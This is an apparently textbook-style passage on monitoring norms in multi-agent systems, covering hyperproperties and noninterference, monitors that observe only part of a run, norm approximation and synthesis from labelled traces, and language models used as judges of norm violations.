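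## A leak that shows only when two sequences are compared

The rule "no send after a read" also blocks harmless messages. Suppose a designer wants to forbid only leaks. The norm is then that public messages must not depend on the secret. Take a program that reads one secret bit, sends one public message and stops. Two possible runs are:

- The secret is 0, and the program sends "yes".
- The secret is 1, and the program sends "no".

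Neither run shows a leak by itself. A program that always sends "yes" can also produce the run with secret 0, and a program that always sends "no" can also produce the run with secret 1. But if a program has exactly these two runs, anyone who knows the program can work out the secret from the message.

### No set of violating runs excludes the pair

The four possible runs are 0-yes, 0-no, 1-yes and 1-no, where the number is the secret and the word is the message. If the norm could be expressed as a set V of violating runs, a program would leak exactly when at least one of its runs was in V.

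1. The program that always sends "yes" has the runs 0-yes and 1-yes and does not leak, so 0-yes is not in V.
2. The program that always sends "no" has the runs 0-no and 1-no and does not leak, so 1-no is not in V.
3. The program with the runs 0-yes and 1-no therefore has no run in V, although it leaks. So V does not express the norm.

*Hypercontracts* (2021) also uses one-bit variables to show that no set of runs captures this kind of norm. V can be any set, even one nobody could describe, so the difficulty does not come from the language in which we write the norm.

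A designer can still prevent every leak by forbidding a set of runs, but that set has to include 0-yes or 1-no, so it also excludes a program that does not leak. "No send after a read" is too strict in this way, and so is any replacement that judges runs one at a time and still prevents every leak.

Recording more of the run's events in each state, as the "has read" flag did, does not help here, because the leaky program and the harmless one can still share a run. If each state also contained the program's code, the two programs would no longer share any runs, and V could contain all the runs of leaky programs. But then someone would have to determine from the code whether a program leaks, which was the original problem.

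### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced the best-known norm of this kind, called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. Let w be any sequence of commands from all the users, and let w∖G be the same sequence without the commands of group G. Then G does not interfere with a user u if, for every w,

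out(w, u) = out(w∖G, u),

where out(w, u) is what the system shows u after w. The equation compares a run with another that may never take place.

Designers can also apply the condition to particular commands. In one of Goguen and Meseguer's examples, the commands for creating, changing and deleting a file must not interfere with u. If the file does not exist at the start, the system must always report to u that it doesn't exist, even after somebody else creates it.

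### Sets of sets of runs

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) model a system as the set of all its runs. A norm on systems is then a set of sets of runs, which they call a hyperproperty. Every ordinary norm corresponds to a hyperproperty, the set of all systems whose runs all comply with it.

The four runs above can form 15 different systems, not counting the empty one. An ordinary norm with k compliant runs allows 2ᵏ − 1 of them, which is 0, 1, 3, 7 or 15. Two common ways to formalise "no leak" allow other numbers:

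- Observational determinism requires any two runs with the same public input to have the same public output. Our program has no public input, so all its runs must have the same message. This allows 6 systems.
- Generalized noninterference requires that, for any two runs, a third run combines the secret of one with the public events of the other. This allows 9 systems, the same 6 and 3 in which both messages are possible whatever the secret.

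Suppose the program tosses a coin to choose its message, so that all four runs are possible. The message reveals nothing about the secret, but observational determinism forbids the program because its messages vary. Generalized noninterference allows it, but that norm depends only on which runs are possible, not on how likely they are. It therefore also allows a program that sends "yes" 99 per cent of the time when the secret is 0 and 1 per cent of the time when it is 1. All four runs are still possible, even though the message almost always reveals the secret.

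Both norms also have a syntactic specification. HyperLTL is an extension of LTL with the quantifiers "for every run" (∀) and "there is a run" (∃). In the formulas given by Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, h is the secret input, l the public input and o the output, and o(π) means that o is true on the run π. Observational determinism is

∀π ∀π′. (l(π) ↔ l(π′)) → G(o(π) ↔ o(π′)),

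and generalized noninterference is

∀π ∀π′ ∃π″. G((h(π) ↔ h(π″)) ∧ (l(π′) ↔ l(π″)) ∧ (o(π′) ↔ o(π″))).

Because the second formula contains "there is", removing runs from a system can make it violate the norm. This can't happen with an ordinary norm, so a guard can enforce one by ruling out some of the system's next steps. But if a guard removes 0-no and 1-yes from the coin-tossing program, only the leaky pair remains. Clarkson and Schneider give a similar example of a system that may output 0, 1 or the secret itself, which is harmless until someone restricts it to the third option.

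### What a finite set of histories can refute

An observer of a real system has only finitely many histories. Clarkson and Schneider assume that the observer can reset the system at any time, so the record can grow in two ways, as histories get longer and as new runs begin. They extend the definitions of safety and liveness accordingly:

- A hyperproperty is hypersafety if every system that violates it has a finite set of histories that no further observation can repair. It is k-safety if k histories are always enough.
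- It is hyperliveness if every finite set of histories could still belong to a compliant system.

| Norm | Histories needed to refute it |
|---|---|
| No send after a read | one |
| Observational determinism | two, with the same public input and different outputs |
| A system that splits a secret into ten shares never outputs all ten, counting all its runs together | at most ten |
| The same norm for any number of shares | finitely many, but no fixed number is always enough |
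| Generalized noninterference | no finite number is enough |
| The mean response time over all runs is at most one second | no finite number is enough |

A program that produces the histories 0-yes and 1-no violates observational determinism, whatever else it does. It may still satisfy generalized noninterference, because it might also have the runs 0-no and 1-yes, which the observer has not seen yet. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) states the general principle that one can repair any violating set of runs by adding a suitable run for each offending pair. Similarly, adding enough fast runs can always bring down the mean response time.

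### What a monitor needs

A monitor for observational determinism has to keep old runs. In the basic algorithm that Finkbeiner describes, the monitor stores every run so far, pairs each new run with the earlier ones, and simulates a finite automaton on each pair. After 1,000 runs there are 499,500 pairs of different runs. *Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* (2021) describes RVHyper, a tool that stores runs in a tree and keeps only one copy of any beginning they share.

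When RVHyper detects a violation, it returns a set of runs as the counterexample, which makes sanctions difficult. If 0-yes happens on Monday and 1-no on Tuesday, 1-no reveals the leak, but in the opposite order 0-yes would have revealed it. It seems more sensible to hold the program's designer responsible than to penalise either run. The monitor can also never confirm that the program complies, because the next run might differ from all the earlier ones.

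For some norms, a monitor that only observes runs can never establish either compliance or a violation. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a norm that requires every run to have a different run as its partner, with a certain event happening at the same positions in both. A run without a partner may still get one later, and a new run may lack a partner even if every run so far has one. Stucki and colleagues therefore give the monitor a model of the system, which it uses to determine which other runs are possible. They use this method to check whether a program collects personal data that it doesn't need.

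If the model is finite and complete, a designer can check the norm before the system starts. According to *OmegaHyper* (2026), this is always possible for norms in HyperLTL, but the computation required rises steeply with each switch between "for every" and "there is". Most published test problems have at most one such switch.

*Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) describes a monitor that constructs some of the runs it needs. In one experiment, a simulated robot crosses a grid of 100 cells to a secret target, passing through a public list of areas. An observer sees only which area the robot is in at each step. The norm requires robots with the same public list to show the same sequence of areas, whatever their targets.

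A monitor that compared only observed runs sometimes needed hundreds of them to find a leak. When the list had more than nine areas, it never found the leak before stopping at 2,048 runs, because a pair of runs that revealed it was too unlikely. A monitor that could also sample more runs with the same public list typically found the leak after one or two observed runs. That count excludes the sampled runs, and sampling requires a simulator or a copy of the system.

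Chalupa and colleagues also tested generalized noninterference on 30 programs, with 200 recorded runs of each. A monitor that looked for the required third run only among the recorded ones reported violations in 27 programs. At least seven of these reports were false because the required runs were possible but had not been recorded. A search through the possible execution paths found them. The search often made monitoring faster too, but for one program it increased the time from about 8 seconds to 25.

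### Where a run begins and ends

Suppose a server answers one query a day, and its secret bit sometimes changes overnight. If each day is a run, the leak shows only when we compare two days. If the server's whole lifetime is one run, then "secret 0, yes, secret 1, no" is a single run, and the norm "the answer never changes" forbids it. In LTL the norm is ¬(F yes ∧ F no), a safety property that an ordinary monitor can check.

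Limits on mean response time depend on the same choice. Suppose a service answers ten requests in half a second each during one run, and a single request in three seconds during another. If the mean within each run must not exceed one second, the second run violates the limit. If the limit applies to the mean over all runs, the service complies, because that mean is about 0.73 seconds. Clarkson and Schneider point out that the limit for each run is an ordinary norm, whereas the limit over all runs is a hyperproperty. If the service records everything as one long run, the two limits are the same.

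A longer run of the server helps expose the leak only if both secrets occur in it. If the secret is always 0, the server answers "yes" for its whole lifetime, and if it is always 1, the server answers "no". The answer never changes in either case, but it still reveals the secret. The four-run proof applies again, with lifetimes in place of days.

To make both cases occur together, one can run two copies of the program side by side and treat each pair of states as one state. The leaky program then has a run that begins with the secrets (0, 1) and continues with the messages (yes, no). The norm becomes G(o₁ ↔ o₂), which means that both copies always have the same output, and one run of the combined system is enough to violate it. Clarkson and Schneider prove that k copies are enough for every k-safety hyperproperty. The method does not work for generalized noninterference, which no fixed number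 of runs can refute.

A guard that stores the server's first answer and blocks any different one does not stop the leak, because the silence reveals that the secret has changed. Repeating the first answer instead would hide later changes, but the first answer would still reveal the first secret.

Secure multi-execution, which Chalupa and colleagues describe as an early use of constructed runs, avoids this by giving a second copy of the program a default value in place of the secret. If the public receives only that copy's messages, those messages cannot depend on the real secret, because the copy never had access to it. This also blocks messages that are supposed to depend on a secret. For example, a login page must respond differently to right and wrong passwords, so its designer has to make an exception for that response.

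## A monitor that misses some of the actions

In a smart home, nobody may open a window while the air conditioner is on. Criado (2018), in *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems*, uses this norm to show what happens when a monitor observes only part of a run. The owner has put a sensor on the window but none on the air conditioner. At the start the window is closed and the air conditioner is off. Later the sensor registers that somebody has opened the window. Two runs fit this record:

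| | First run | Second run | The monitor's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | somebody turns on the air conditioner | nothing happens | nothing |
| Step 2 | somebody opens the window | somebody opens the window | window opened |
| Verdict | violation | compliant | undecided |

The opening is fully visible, but the monitor can't classify it, because its status depends on an earlier action that no sensor covers.

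Under a norm such as "nobody may raise the thermostat", a monitor that misses one raise misses one violation and can still classify all the others. Under a sequence-based norm, missing one event can affect how the monitor classifies any number of later ones. For example, a monitor that misses the second bell in an examination cannot classify any of the lines that candidates write afterwards.

### When a gap leaves the verdict open

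If an invigilator hears the second bell and then sees a candidate write, the violation is certain whatever else he missed, because nothing that happens after the bell makes writing legal again. The air-conditioner norm is different because its prohibition can end. A monitor that records "on" and later "window opened" may have missed an "off" in between, and if it ignores that possibility, it may report a violation that never happened. Missing an "on" causes it to overlook violations.

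*Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer, 2020) constructs monitors that never report a false violation. In its example, a program goes through a collection item by item, and it must not change the collection ("update") and then ask for the next item ("next"). The monitor misses some events but records how many it missed. After "create, two unknown events, update, next", the run is a violation whatever the unknown events were, so the monitor reports it. After "create, next, next, update, one unknown event", the unknown event may be a "next", which would be a violation, or a second "update", which would not, so the monitor reports nothing.

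If each lost event could have been either of two actions, ten lost events allow 1,024 different runs. The monitor keeps only the set of states that the norm's automaton could be in, rather than a list of every run, and reports a violation when "violated" is the only state left. Kushwaha and colleagues prove that no other monitor can report more violations from the same record without sometimes reporting one that didn't happen.

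The automaton for the window norm has the states "off", "on" and "violated". With only a window sensor, "off" always remains possible, so this monitor would never report anything. To get verdicts, the owner has to change the norm, the sensors or what the monitor can infer.

### Weakening the norm

Alechina and colleagues (2014) keep an imperfect monitor and replace the ideal norm with a weaker one that the monitor can check perfectly. In their example, a car passes positions 1, 2 and 3 on a ring road, and its speed at position 2 is 60, 70 or 80 mph. The ideal norm forbids driving faster than 60 mph between positions 1 and 3, but the camera detects only whether the speed is above 70 mph.

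| Speed at position 2 | Ideal norm | Camera | Weakened norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | complied with | 70 or less | complied with |
| 70 | violated | 70 or less | complied with |
| 80 | violated | above 70 | violated |

Under the ideal norm, the monitor returns "undefined" for the first two rows because the camera cannot distinguish a compliant run from a violating one. The weakened norm forbids only speeds above 70, which the camera can always detect.

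A norm is an approximation if every run that violates it also violates the ideal norm, so nobody is punished unfairly. The optimal approximation is the one whose violations include those of every other approximation, so it misses as few real violations as possible without adding false ones. This has to hold in every system that satisfies the designer's background assumptions, such as "a car has only one speed at a time". Otherwise the approximation might depend on a coincidence in one system and fail when the agents gain a new option.

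The algorithm works on the parts of a conditional norm, which are its condition, the required or forbidden state, and its deadline:

1. List every combination of answers to the yes-or-no questions that the monitor can ask about a state.
2. For each part of the norm, construct an inner version, which is true when the answers guarantee that the part is true, and an outer version, which is true when the answers leave this possible.
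3. For a prohibition, use the inner versions of the condition and the forbidden state, and the outer version of the deadline.
4. For an obligation, use the inner versions of the condition and the deadline, and the outer version of the required state.

The new prohibition is violated only when the norm has certainly started, the forbidden state has certainly occurred, and the deadline cannot have arrived yet. In the speed example, the answer "above 70" guarantees that the car is going faster than 60, but "70 or less" does not, so the inner version of "faster than 60" is "faster than 70".

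With k questions there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, so the algorithm can take exponential time. Alechina and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable. They show that approximating norms is at least as hard as finding an interpolant, a formula that follows from one formula, implies another, and uses only the vocabulary they share. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, some interpolants are exponentially long. However, the designer needs to compute the approximation only once.

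An optimal approximation can still be useless. With only a window sensor, no reading guarantees that the air conditioner is on, so the inner version of the condition is "false", the approximated norm never comes into force, and nobody can violate it. Even a useful approximation changes what agents can do without being caught. For example, a driver who knows about this camera can drive at 70. Alechina and colleagues point out that agents who take norms into account need to know which norms are actually in force.

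### Reconstructing the missing actions

Some norms cannot be changed to suit a monitor's sensors. An online marketplace, for instance, cannot rewrite trading law. In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, Criado and Such (2015) therefore leave the norm and the sensors unchanged and infer the unobserved actions. The norm approximation uses only facts about single states, but Criado and Such also use the preconditions and effects of actions, which link each state to the next.

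In their example, three robots move between six offices, A to F, and no robot may enter an office that was occupied at the start of the step. Every robot has to move at every step. Cameras cover only the corridors A–B, B–C and B–F.

| | Starts in | First move | Second move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | A | to B (seen) | to C (seen) |
| Robot 2 | D | to A (unseen) | to E (unseen) |
| Robot 3 | E | to A (unseen) | to B (seen) |

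Robots 2 and 3 both broke the norm on their first move, because Robot 1 was in A when the step began. A monitor that uses only the camera images detects neither violation. But the cameras show Robot 3 going from A to B on its second move, so its first move must have been from E to A.

Full reconstruction searches for every combination of unseen actions that fits the known states before and after the step, and accepts the actions that all the combinations share. Two combinations fit here. Robot 3 goes to A in both, while Robot 2 goes to A in one and to E in the other. The monitor therefore identifies Robot 3's violation. It reports nothing about Robot 2, although Robot 2 breaks the norm in both combinations because A and E were both occupied.

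Approximate reconstruction lists the possible actions of each unseen robot separately. If a robot had only one option, the monitor records that action as fact and repeats the process with the new information. If a robot had several options and all were forbidden, as with Robot 2, the monitor reports what Criado and Such call a "discovered" violation, where it has established who broke the norm but not how. The time needed for full reconstruction can grow exponentially, whereas the time for approximate reconstruction grows with the number of possible actions times the square of the number of agents.

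The monitor records that Robot 2 moved from D to E, but the robot went to A. If the possible violations differ in seriousness, Criado and Such suggest presuming innocence and charging the agent with the least serious one. Even that seems harsh here, because both offices next to D were occupied and Robot 2 had no legal move. Criado and Such note that their method detects violations but does not determine who is responsible, and that cases like this may mean the norm is badly designed.

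They tested the method in simulations of this scenario with random corridors and cameras. The robots chose their moves at random for 100 steps, and each experiment ran 100 times. The large scenarios had up to 500 offices and 250 robots. The small ones had up to 10 offices and 5 robots, because full reconstruction was too slow for anything bigger. The table gives the percentage of violations detected, with identified violations before the plus sign and discovered ones after it.

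| Corridors with cameras | Large: no reconstruction | Large: approximate | Small: no reconstruction | Small: full | Small: approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 14 + 9 | 16 | 32 | 32 + 6 |
| 40% | 31 | 40 + 12 | 32 | 68 | 67 + 5 |
| 60% | 55 | 71 + 10 | 56 | 88 | 88 + 3 |
| 80% | 78 | 91 + 4 | 76 | 99 | 99 + 0 |

Reconstruction helps most when agents have few options. In large buildings with only as many corridors as offices, the approximate method raised detection from 51 to 98 per cent. When corridors connected every pair of offices, detection rose only from 42 to 56 per cent.

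A second set of simulations used randomly generated actions and norms, including obligations. Some actions were possible only if another agent acted at the same time. Full reconstruction takes such connections into account and did better here than the approximate method. In the small scenarios, a monitor that observed 40 per cent of actions detected 32 per cent of violations without reconstruction, 45 per cent with the approximate method and 56 per cent with full reconstruction.

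These figures come from agents that act at random. A robot that knew where the cameras were could use only the corridors without them, and the simulations don't show how much the monitor would gain from reconstruction in that case. The monitor's inferences also depend on a correct model of the building. If Robot 2 could have waited in D, or left through a door missing from the plan, the monitor's accusation might be false.

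### Choosing sensors on a budget

More sensors would reduce the need for inference, but they cost money. In Criado's smart home, two further norms forbid raising and lowering the thermostat. The owner has a budget of 5. A device that observes the air conditioner and its thermostat costs 5, and the window sensor costs 1. Criado's monitor chooses sensors by coverage, the share of each norm's elements that they reveal. These elements are the regulated action and the conditions that start and end the norm.

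| Sensors | Cost | No raising | No lowering | No opening while on | Total coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Air conditioner | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 8/3 |
| Both | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The owner can't afford both devices, so the monitor uses only the air-conditioner device. It detects every change to the thermostat and when the window norm is in force, but not whether anybody opens the window. The window norm needs both devices because it relates two events, whereas each thermostat norm concerns only one. A tight budget therefore tends to favour event-based norms.

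The coverage score gives partial credit for the window norm even when the monitor cannot detect any violation of it. This partial credit ensures that adding a sensor to a larger set never raises the score by more than adding it to a smaller one, as Criado proves. If only fully covered norms counted, this property would fail, because the window sensor would add nothing to the score alone but a full norm's credit when added to the other device.

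The property matters because finding the best set of sensors is NP-hard, which means no fast method is known and few computer scientists expect one. Criado's algorithm instead builds one set by repeatedly adding the sensor with the highest coverage and another by adding the one with the highest coverage per unit of cost, then keeps the better set. The property guarantees that this set achieves at least about 32 per cent of the best possible coverage.

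It did much better in small simulations, where the monitor detected 83 to 89 per cent of the violations and fulfilments that an optimal choice of sensors would have detected. The monitor also detected 7 to 29 per cent more than one equipped with as many cheap sensors as possible.

Criado also compared it with a monitor that predicts the agents' next actions and switches between sensors at every step. That monitor did slightly better in the random simulations but much worse in three of four standard test domains, where the agents' actions were hard to predict. Switching is also a problem for obligations, because to establish that an agent failed to act, a monitor has to watch for that action the whole time the obligation is in force.

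### Sharing observations

Several monitors may together observe everything a norm depends on. *Norm Monitoring Through Observation Sharing* (Testerink, Dastani and Meyer) studies networks in which each monitor passes its observations to its neighbours and each message takes one step. In the paper's example, a car on a priority lane must leave the lane or have a permit before traffic becomes dense. One monitor observes the lane, another the traffic density and a third the permits. The density monitor is between the other two and is responsible for the norm.

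Suppose the car is on the lane without a permit when traffic becomes dense at step 1, and obtains a permit at step 2. The density monitor detects the violation at step 2, when the other two observations from step 1 arrive. If the lane monitor were responsible, it would report nothing until step 3, because the permit observation travels two links and a compliant run would still be possible until it arrived.

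Testerink and colleagues also point out that one monitor can detect violations that another misses, without the two exchanging messages. Suppose visitors may enter a building through either of two gates and must sign in at the desk. If one monitor observes the front gate and the desk, and another observes the back gate and the desk, each misses violations by visitors who use the other gate, but together they detect every violation.

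These results assume that every message arrives on schedule. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, consider an adversary who can delay or suppress messages but not forge them. Their main theorem applies to the rule "no send after a read" if a file server reports the reads and a network gateway reports the sends. In one run, the program reads a file and then sends a message, and the adversary suppresses the report of the read. In another, the program only sends the message. In both runs, the verifier receives only the report of the send. If it must answer "violation" or "compliant" by a deadline, it gives the same answer in both runs and is wrong in one. A verifier that must meet deadlines without making mistakes therefore needs a third answer, "unknown". If one device reported both reads and sends, the theorem would not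 apply.

Kekatos and colleagues number each device's events so that "unknown" does not become the usual answer. If the file server's event 8 arrives without event 7, the verifier can detect that event 7 is missing. A missing final event leaves no such gap, so each device also regularly sends the highest number it has used. If that message does not arrive in time, the verifier treats the device's record as incomplete. In tests on a robot swarm, this protocol never reported compliance when a violation had occurred, while a simpler one did so three times.

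For "no send after a read", the verifier can report a violation as soon as it has both events, even if others are missing. Under the air-conditioner norm, it would have to make sure its record was complete before reporting a violation, because a missing "off" event could show that none occurred. Numbering also reveals only events that a device recorded and the network lost, so it doesn't help in a home that has no sensor on the air conditioner.

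### Missed violations or false accusations

Most of these methods accept missed violations in order to avoid false accusations, but each avoids them only under its own assumptions.

| Method | Violations it misses | When it accuses falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking all possible runs | those whose record also fits a compliant run | if events go missing in ways the loss model excludes |
| Weakening the norm | those the weaker norm permits | if the background assumptions are wrong |
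| Reconstructing actions | those where an unseen agent may have acted legally | if an agent has an option that the model lacks |
| Choosing sensors on a budget | those that need a sensor the owner did not buy | if a sensor gives wrong readings |
| Sharing observations | those that depend on facts no connected monitor observes | if a late message looks like an event that did not happen |

A monitor can instead estimate how likely a violation is. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci, 2013) discusses techniques for doing this when the monitor has missed some events in a run. Suppose records from similar homes show that the air conditioner was on in 90 of 100 cases when somebody opened a window. A monitor that reports every opening then misses no violations, but one report in ten is false. Criado objects that such estimates need training data, which designers often lack, and that a verdict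 may change if a missing event is found later.

Which error is worse depends on what follows a report. Avoiding false accusations makes sense if the system fines people automatically, but missing a violation may be worse if a report only leads somebody to check. In that case, a designer can reverse the approximation by swapping the inner and outer versions in every part of the norm. The resulting stricter norm catches every violation of the ideal one, but also flags some compliant runs. For the smart home, it forbids opening the window at all. For the speed camera, it flags every car that passes position 2, because a reading of "70 or less" never rules out 70.

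## Deriving a written norm from labelled sequences

Even an imperfect monitor needs a norm to check, and sometimes nobody has written one. For example, a traffic authority may know which recorded journeys ended in a collision, but "do not collide" would be useless as a norm because drivers do not directly control whether they collide. The records may show that collisions happen when cars go very fast, and drivers do control their speed. The recorded journeys are a finite sample of good and bad runs, which gives the authority part of a semantic specification. It wants a syntactic specification that it can announce to drivers.

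*The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* states this problem precisely. Given a set of traces, each labelled good or bad according to whether the system met its objective, the task is to find a conditional norm that every bad trace violates and no good trace does. The norm is of the kind used for the Milan charge, but without a sanction. A trace violates a prohibition (cond, P(φ), d) if cond is true in some state, φ is true in that state or a later one, and d is not true in any state strictly between them. A trace violates an obligation (cond, O(φ), d) if cond is true in some state, d is true in that state or a later one, and φ is not true in any state from the first to the second, inclusive.

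A formula can describe any finite set of states by listing them, so finding the three parts of a prohibition means choosing three sets of states: those that start the prohibition, those it forbids and those that end it.

### Four sequences and one norm

Suppose a program can read a confidential file, wipe its memory and send a message. An investigator has found out which of four runs leaked the file.

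| Trace | Label |
|---|---|
| send, read | good |
| read, send | bad |
| read, wipe, send | good |
| wipe, read, send | bad |

Each bad trace contains the same events as a good one in a different order, so no list of forbidden events fits the labels. There are 8 ways to choose each set from three kinds of state, which gives 512 possible prohibitions. We can find the right one by elimination:

1. The trace "read, send" is bad. Neither event can be a violation by itself, because the good trace "send, read" contains both. So a read must start the prohibition, and a send must be forbidden.
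2. The trace "read, wipe, send" is good, so a wipe must end the prohibition.
3. A wipe can neither start the prohibition nor be forbidden, because either would make "read, wipe, send" a violation.

The result is (read, P(send), wipe), which means "after reading the file, do not send anything until you have wiped your memory". It also classifies the fourth trace correctly, because the wipe there comes before the read.

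The obligation (read, O(wipe), send), which means "after reading the file, wipe your memory before you send anything", fits the labels equally well. The two norms differ only if a program can wipe its memory in the same step as the read or the send. Such a wipe fulfils the obligation, but the prohibition ends in time only if the wipe comes strictly between the read and the send. The four traces give the designer no reason to prefer either norm.

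### Labels that no conditional norm fits

Suppose a program may send customer data to the sales office and staff data to the payroll office, but may not send customer data to payroll or staff data to sales.

| Trace | Label |
|---|---|
| read customer data, send to sales | good |
| read staff data, send to payroll | good |
| read customer data, send to payroll | bad |
| read staff data, send to sales | bad |

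To catch both bad traces, a single prohibition would have to start at either read and forbid either send, so it would also flag the good traces. A single obligation fails for the same reason. Two prohibitions, one for each kind of data, solve the problem.

Sometimes no set of conditional norms can separate the good traces from the bad. In the paper's example, the trace s₁, s₂, s₃ is good and s₁, s₁, s₂, s₃ is bad. Let s₁ be a wrong password, s₂ the right one and s₃ the opening of an account, so that two wrong attempts in a row are bad. If a violation in the bad trace starts at the first wrong attempt, there is also one starting at the second, because both attempts are the same state and fewer states lie between the start and end of the violation. But from the second attempt onwards, the bad trace is identical to the good one, so the good trace violates any conditional norm that the bad trace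 violates.

The LTL formula G(wrong → X ¬wrong) separates the two traces, but a conditional norm cannot distinguish one wrong attempt from two, because its parts contain no temporal operators.

### Why the search is hard

Checking a proposed norm against the traces is fast, but the paper proves that deciding whether a suitable norm exists is NP-complete, so no fast method is known. The result holds for prohibitions, for obligations and for sets of at most m norms.

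The proof translates a standard NP-complete problem, 3SAT, into labelled traces. In 3SAT, we have a list of clauses such as "x or not y or z" and look for truth values that make them all true. Each variable x becomes two states, x⁺ for "true" and x⁻ for "false". Some short traces ensure that a state s starts the prohibition and that a state t is forbidden. The others determine which states end it:

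- The trace s, x⁻, x⁺, t is good, so at least one of x⁻ and x⁺ ends the prohibition.
- The trace s, x⁻, t, s, x⁺, t is bad, so at least one of them does not.
- The trace s, x⁺, y⁻, z⁺, t is good, so at least one of x⁺, y⁻ and z⁺ ends the prohibition. This is the clause "x or not y or z".

A prohibition that fits all the traces thus gives each variable one truth value and makes every clause true. Choosing the deadline is as hard as 3SAT, even when the condition and the forbidden state are fixed. A good trace shows that some state between s and t ended the prohibition, but not which one. In the example with the wiped memory, only one event came between the read and the send, so there was only one possible deadline.

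### Changing an existing norm

A designer may prefer to change an accepted norm as little as possible. Suppose the current norm is "never send after a read". It wrongly flags "read, wipe, send", and making "wipe" a deadline corrects this with a single change. The paper defines a distance between norms, for example the number of alternatives added to or removed from the three formulas. The problem is then to decide whether some norm within distance m of the current one fits the labels.

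This problem is also NP-complete. If m is as large as the greatest possible distance between two norms, any norm is allowed, and the problem is the same as finding one from scratch.

The designer might relax the current norm if it flags traces labelled good, or strengthen it if it misses traces labelled bad. In an example from *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, cars may not exceed 15 km/h on a 10 km road, but the objective is for no car to spend more than 35 minutes there. A car that obeys the limit needs at least 40 minutes. Raising the limit to 20 km/h reduces this to 30 minutes. The designer could also apply the old limit only in heavy traffic, or only on the first half of the road.

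### Real logs

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so not every log is necessarily difficult, and programs for solving 3SAT often handle large practical problems. The number of different states matters more than the length of the log. With 20 kinds of state there are 8²⁰ possible prohibitions (more than 10¹⁸), whereas doubling the number of traces only doubles the time needed to check each prohibition.

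Wrong labels may be a more serious problem. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) had people review 600 recorded runs of language-model agents, and the review changed 32 of the original labels (5.3 per cent). If two identical traces have different labels, no norm in any language fits both. Identical traces can have different labels even when the labels are right, for example if two cars behaved identically but one hit a patch of ice that the log did not record. A designer then needs a norm that fits most of the traces, and the paper leaves finding one to future work.

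### Why a perfect fit is not enough

Suppose the program can also compress data. None of the four traces contains this event, so the labels don't determine whether compressing ends the prohibition. A norm that ends the prohibition after compression and one that keeps it both fit all four traces, but "read, compress, send" violates only the second.

A designer can also fit a norm to the examples by memorising them. If every state includes the exact time, each bad trace contains states that occur in no good trace. The designer can use these states as both the condition and the forbidden states, so that being in one of them is a violation. This norm classifies every example correctly, but it cannot detect later violations because those times have passed.

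More examples help if new sequences come from the same source. A norm that misclassifies more than 5 per cent of all sequences has a chance of less than 0.95¹⁸¹ of fitting 181 independent examples. Multiplying this by the 512 possible prohibitions shows that the chance of any such prohibition fitting all 181 is below 5 per cent, so one that does fit them probably misclassifies no more than 5 per cent of sequences. With 20 kinds of state, the same argument requires about 870 examples. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of kinds of state, while the number of possible norms grows exponentially.

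This argument fails if states include exact times, because every new example then brings new states. The norm itself may also bring new states once it is in force. For example, if programs have to wipe their memory before sending a file, some may start printing it instead, and the old traces contain no printing.

### Asking a language model to judge

A designer who can describe a norm in ordinary words could skip the formula and ask a language model whether a sequence violates the norm. The designer would then need labelled sequences only to test the model.

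*Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) reports an early pilot study using 80 generated stories about a family at home, each with 6 to 30 events. Three models judged whether each story violated any of ten norms, such as "you should not enter an occupied bathroom". ChatGPT-4 agreed with the majority view of three people in 86 per cent of cases, Mixtral in 81 and Llama 2 in 58. All three models did better on prohibitions than on obligations.

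ChatGPT-4 missed 51 per cent of the violations and raised a false alarm in 4 per cent of the other cases. Combined with its overall score of 86 per cent, this implies that about a fifth of the cases were violations. A program that always answered "no violation" would therefore have scored about 79 per cent, which is not much lower. The results also depended on the prompt. For example, He and colleagues had to tell the models that events missing from the story had not happened.

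Later models score higher on short stories. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, tested five models on 30 stories of about 100 words, with eight questions about each. GPT-4o answered 98.75 per cent of the questions correctly when the stories were text and 92.5 per cent when they were comic strips. The hardest stories were those in which somebody punishes bystanders for not punishing a violator. Because the stories are so short, the results are weak evidence of how well models handle long sequences.

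In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2025) paired recordings of a web agent, averaging 9.3 actions each, with written policies. On this test, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89.8 per cent accuracy and Llama 3.3 70B reached 90.5. A much smaller model that Wen and colleagues trained on labelled pairs reached 90.1. When people relabelled 287 of the pairs, they agreed with only 89.8 per cent of the original labels, so differences between scores near 90 per cent mean little.

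The small model also learned from labelled sequences, but nobody can read its rule as a formula. It generalised to kinds of websites absent from its training data, with an average accuracy of 90.8 per cent, compared with 93.3 per cent on familiar kinds. Most of its errors were missed violations, often of policies that depend on a running total, such as spending limits.

Other results are less encouraging about learning from examples. *NormGym* (2026) reports that language-model agents learned norms only from their own violations, not from other agents' violations or compliant behaviour, and that training hardly improved this.

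### Long sequences

A judge that reads only recent events can miss violations that depend on earlier ones. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) uses a cheap model to judge each agent from its last three rounds. This model agreed with a more expensive one on 81 to 89 per cent of agents and tended to miss violations. These figures don't measure agreement with people.

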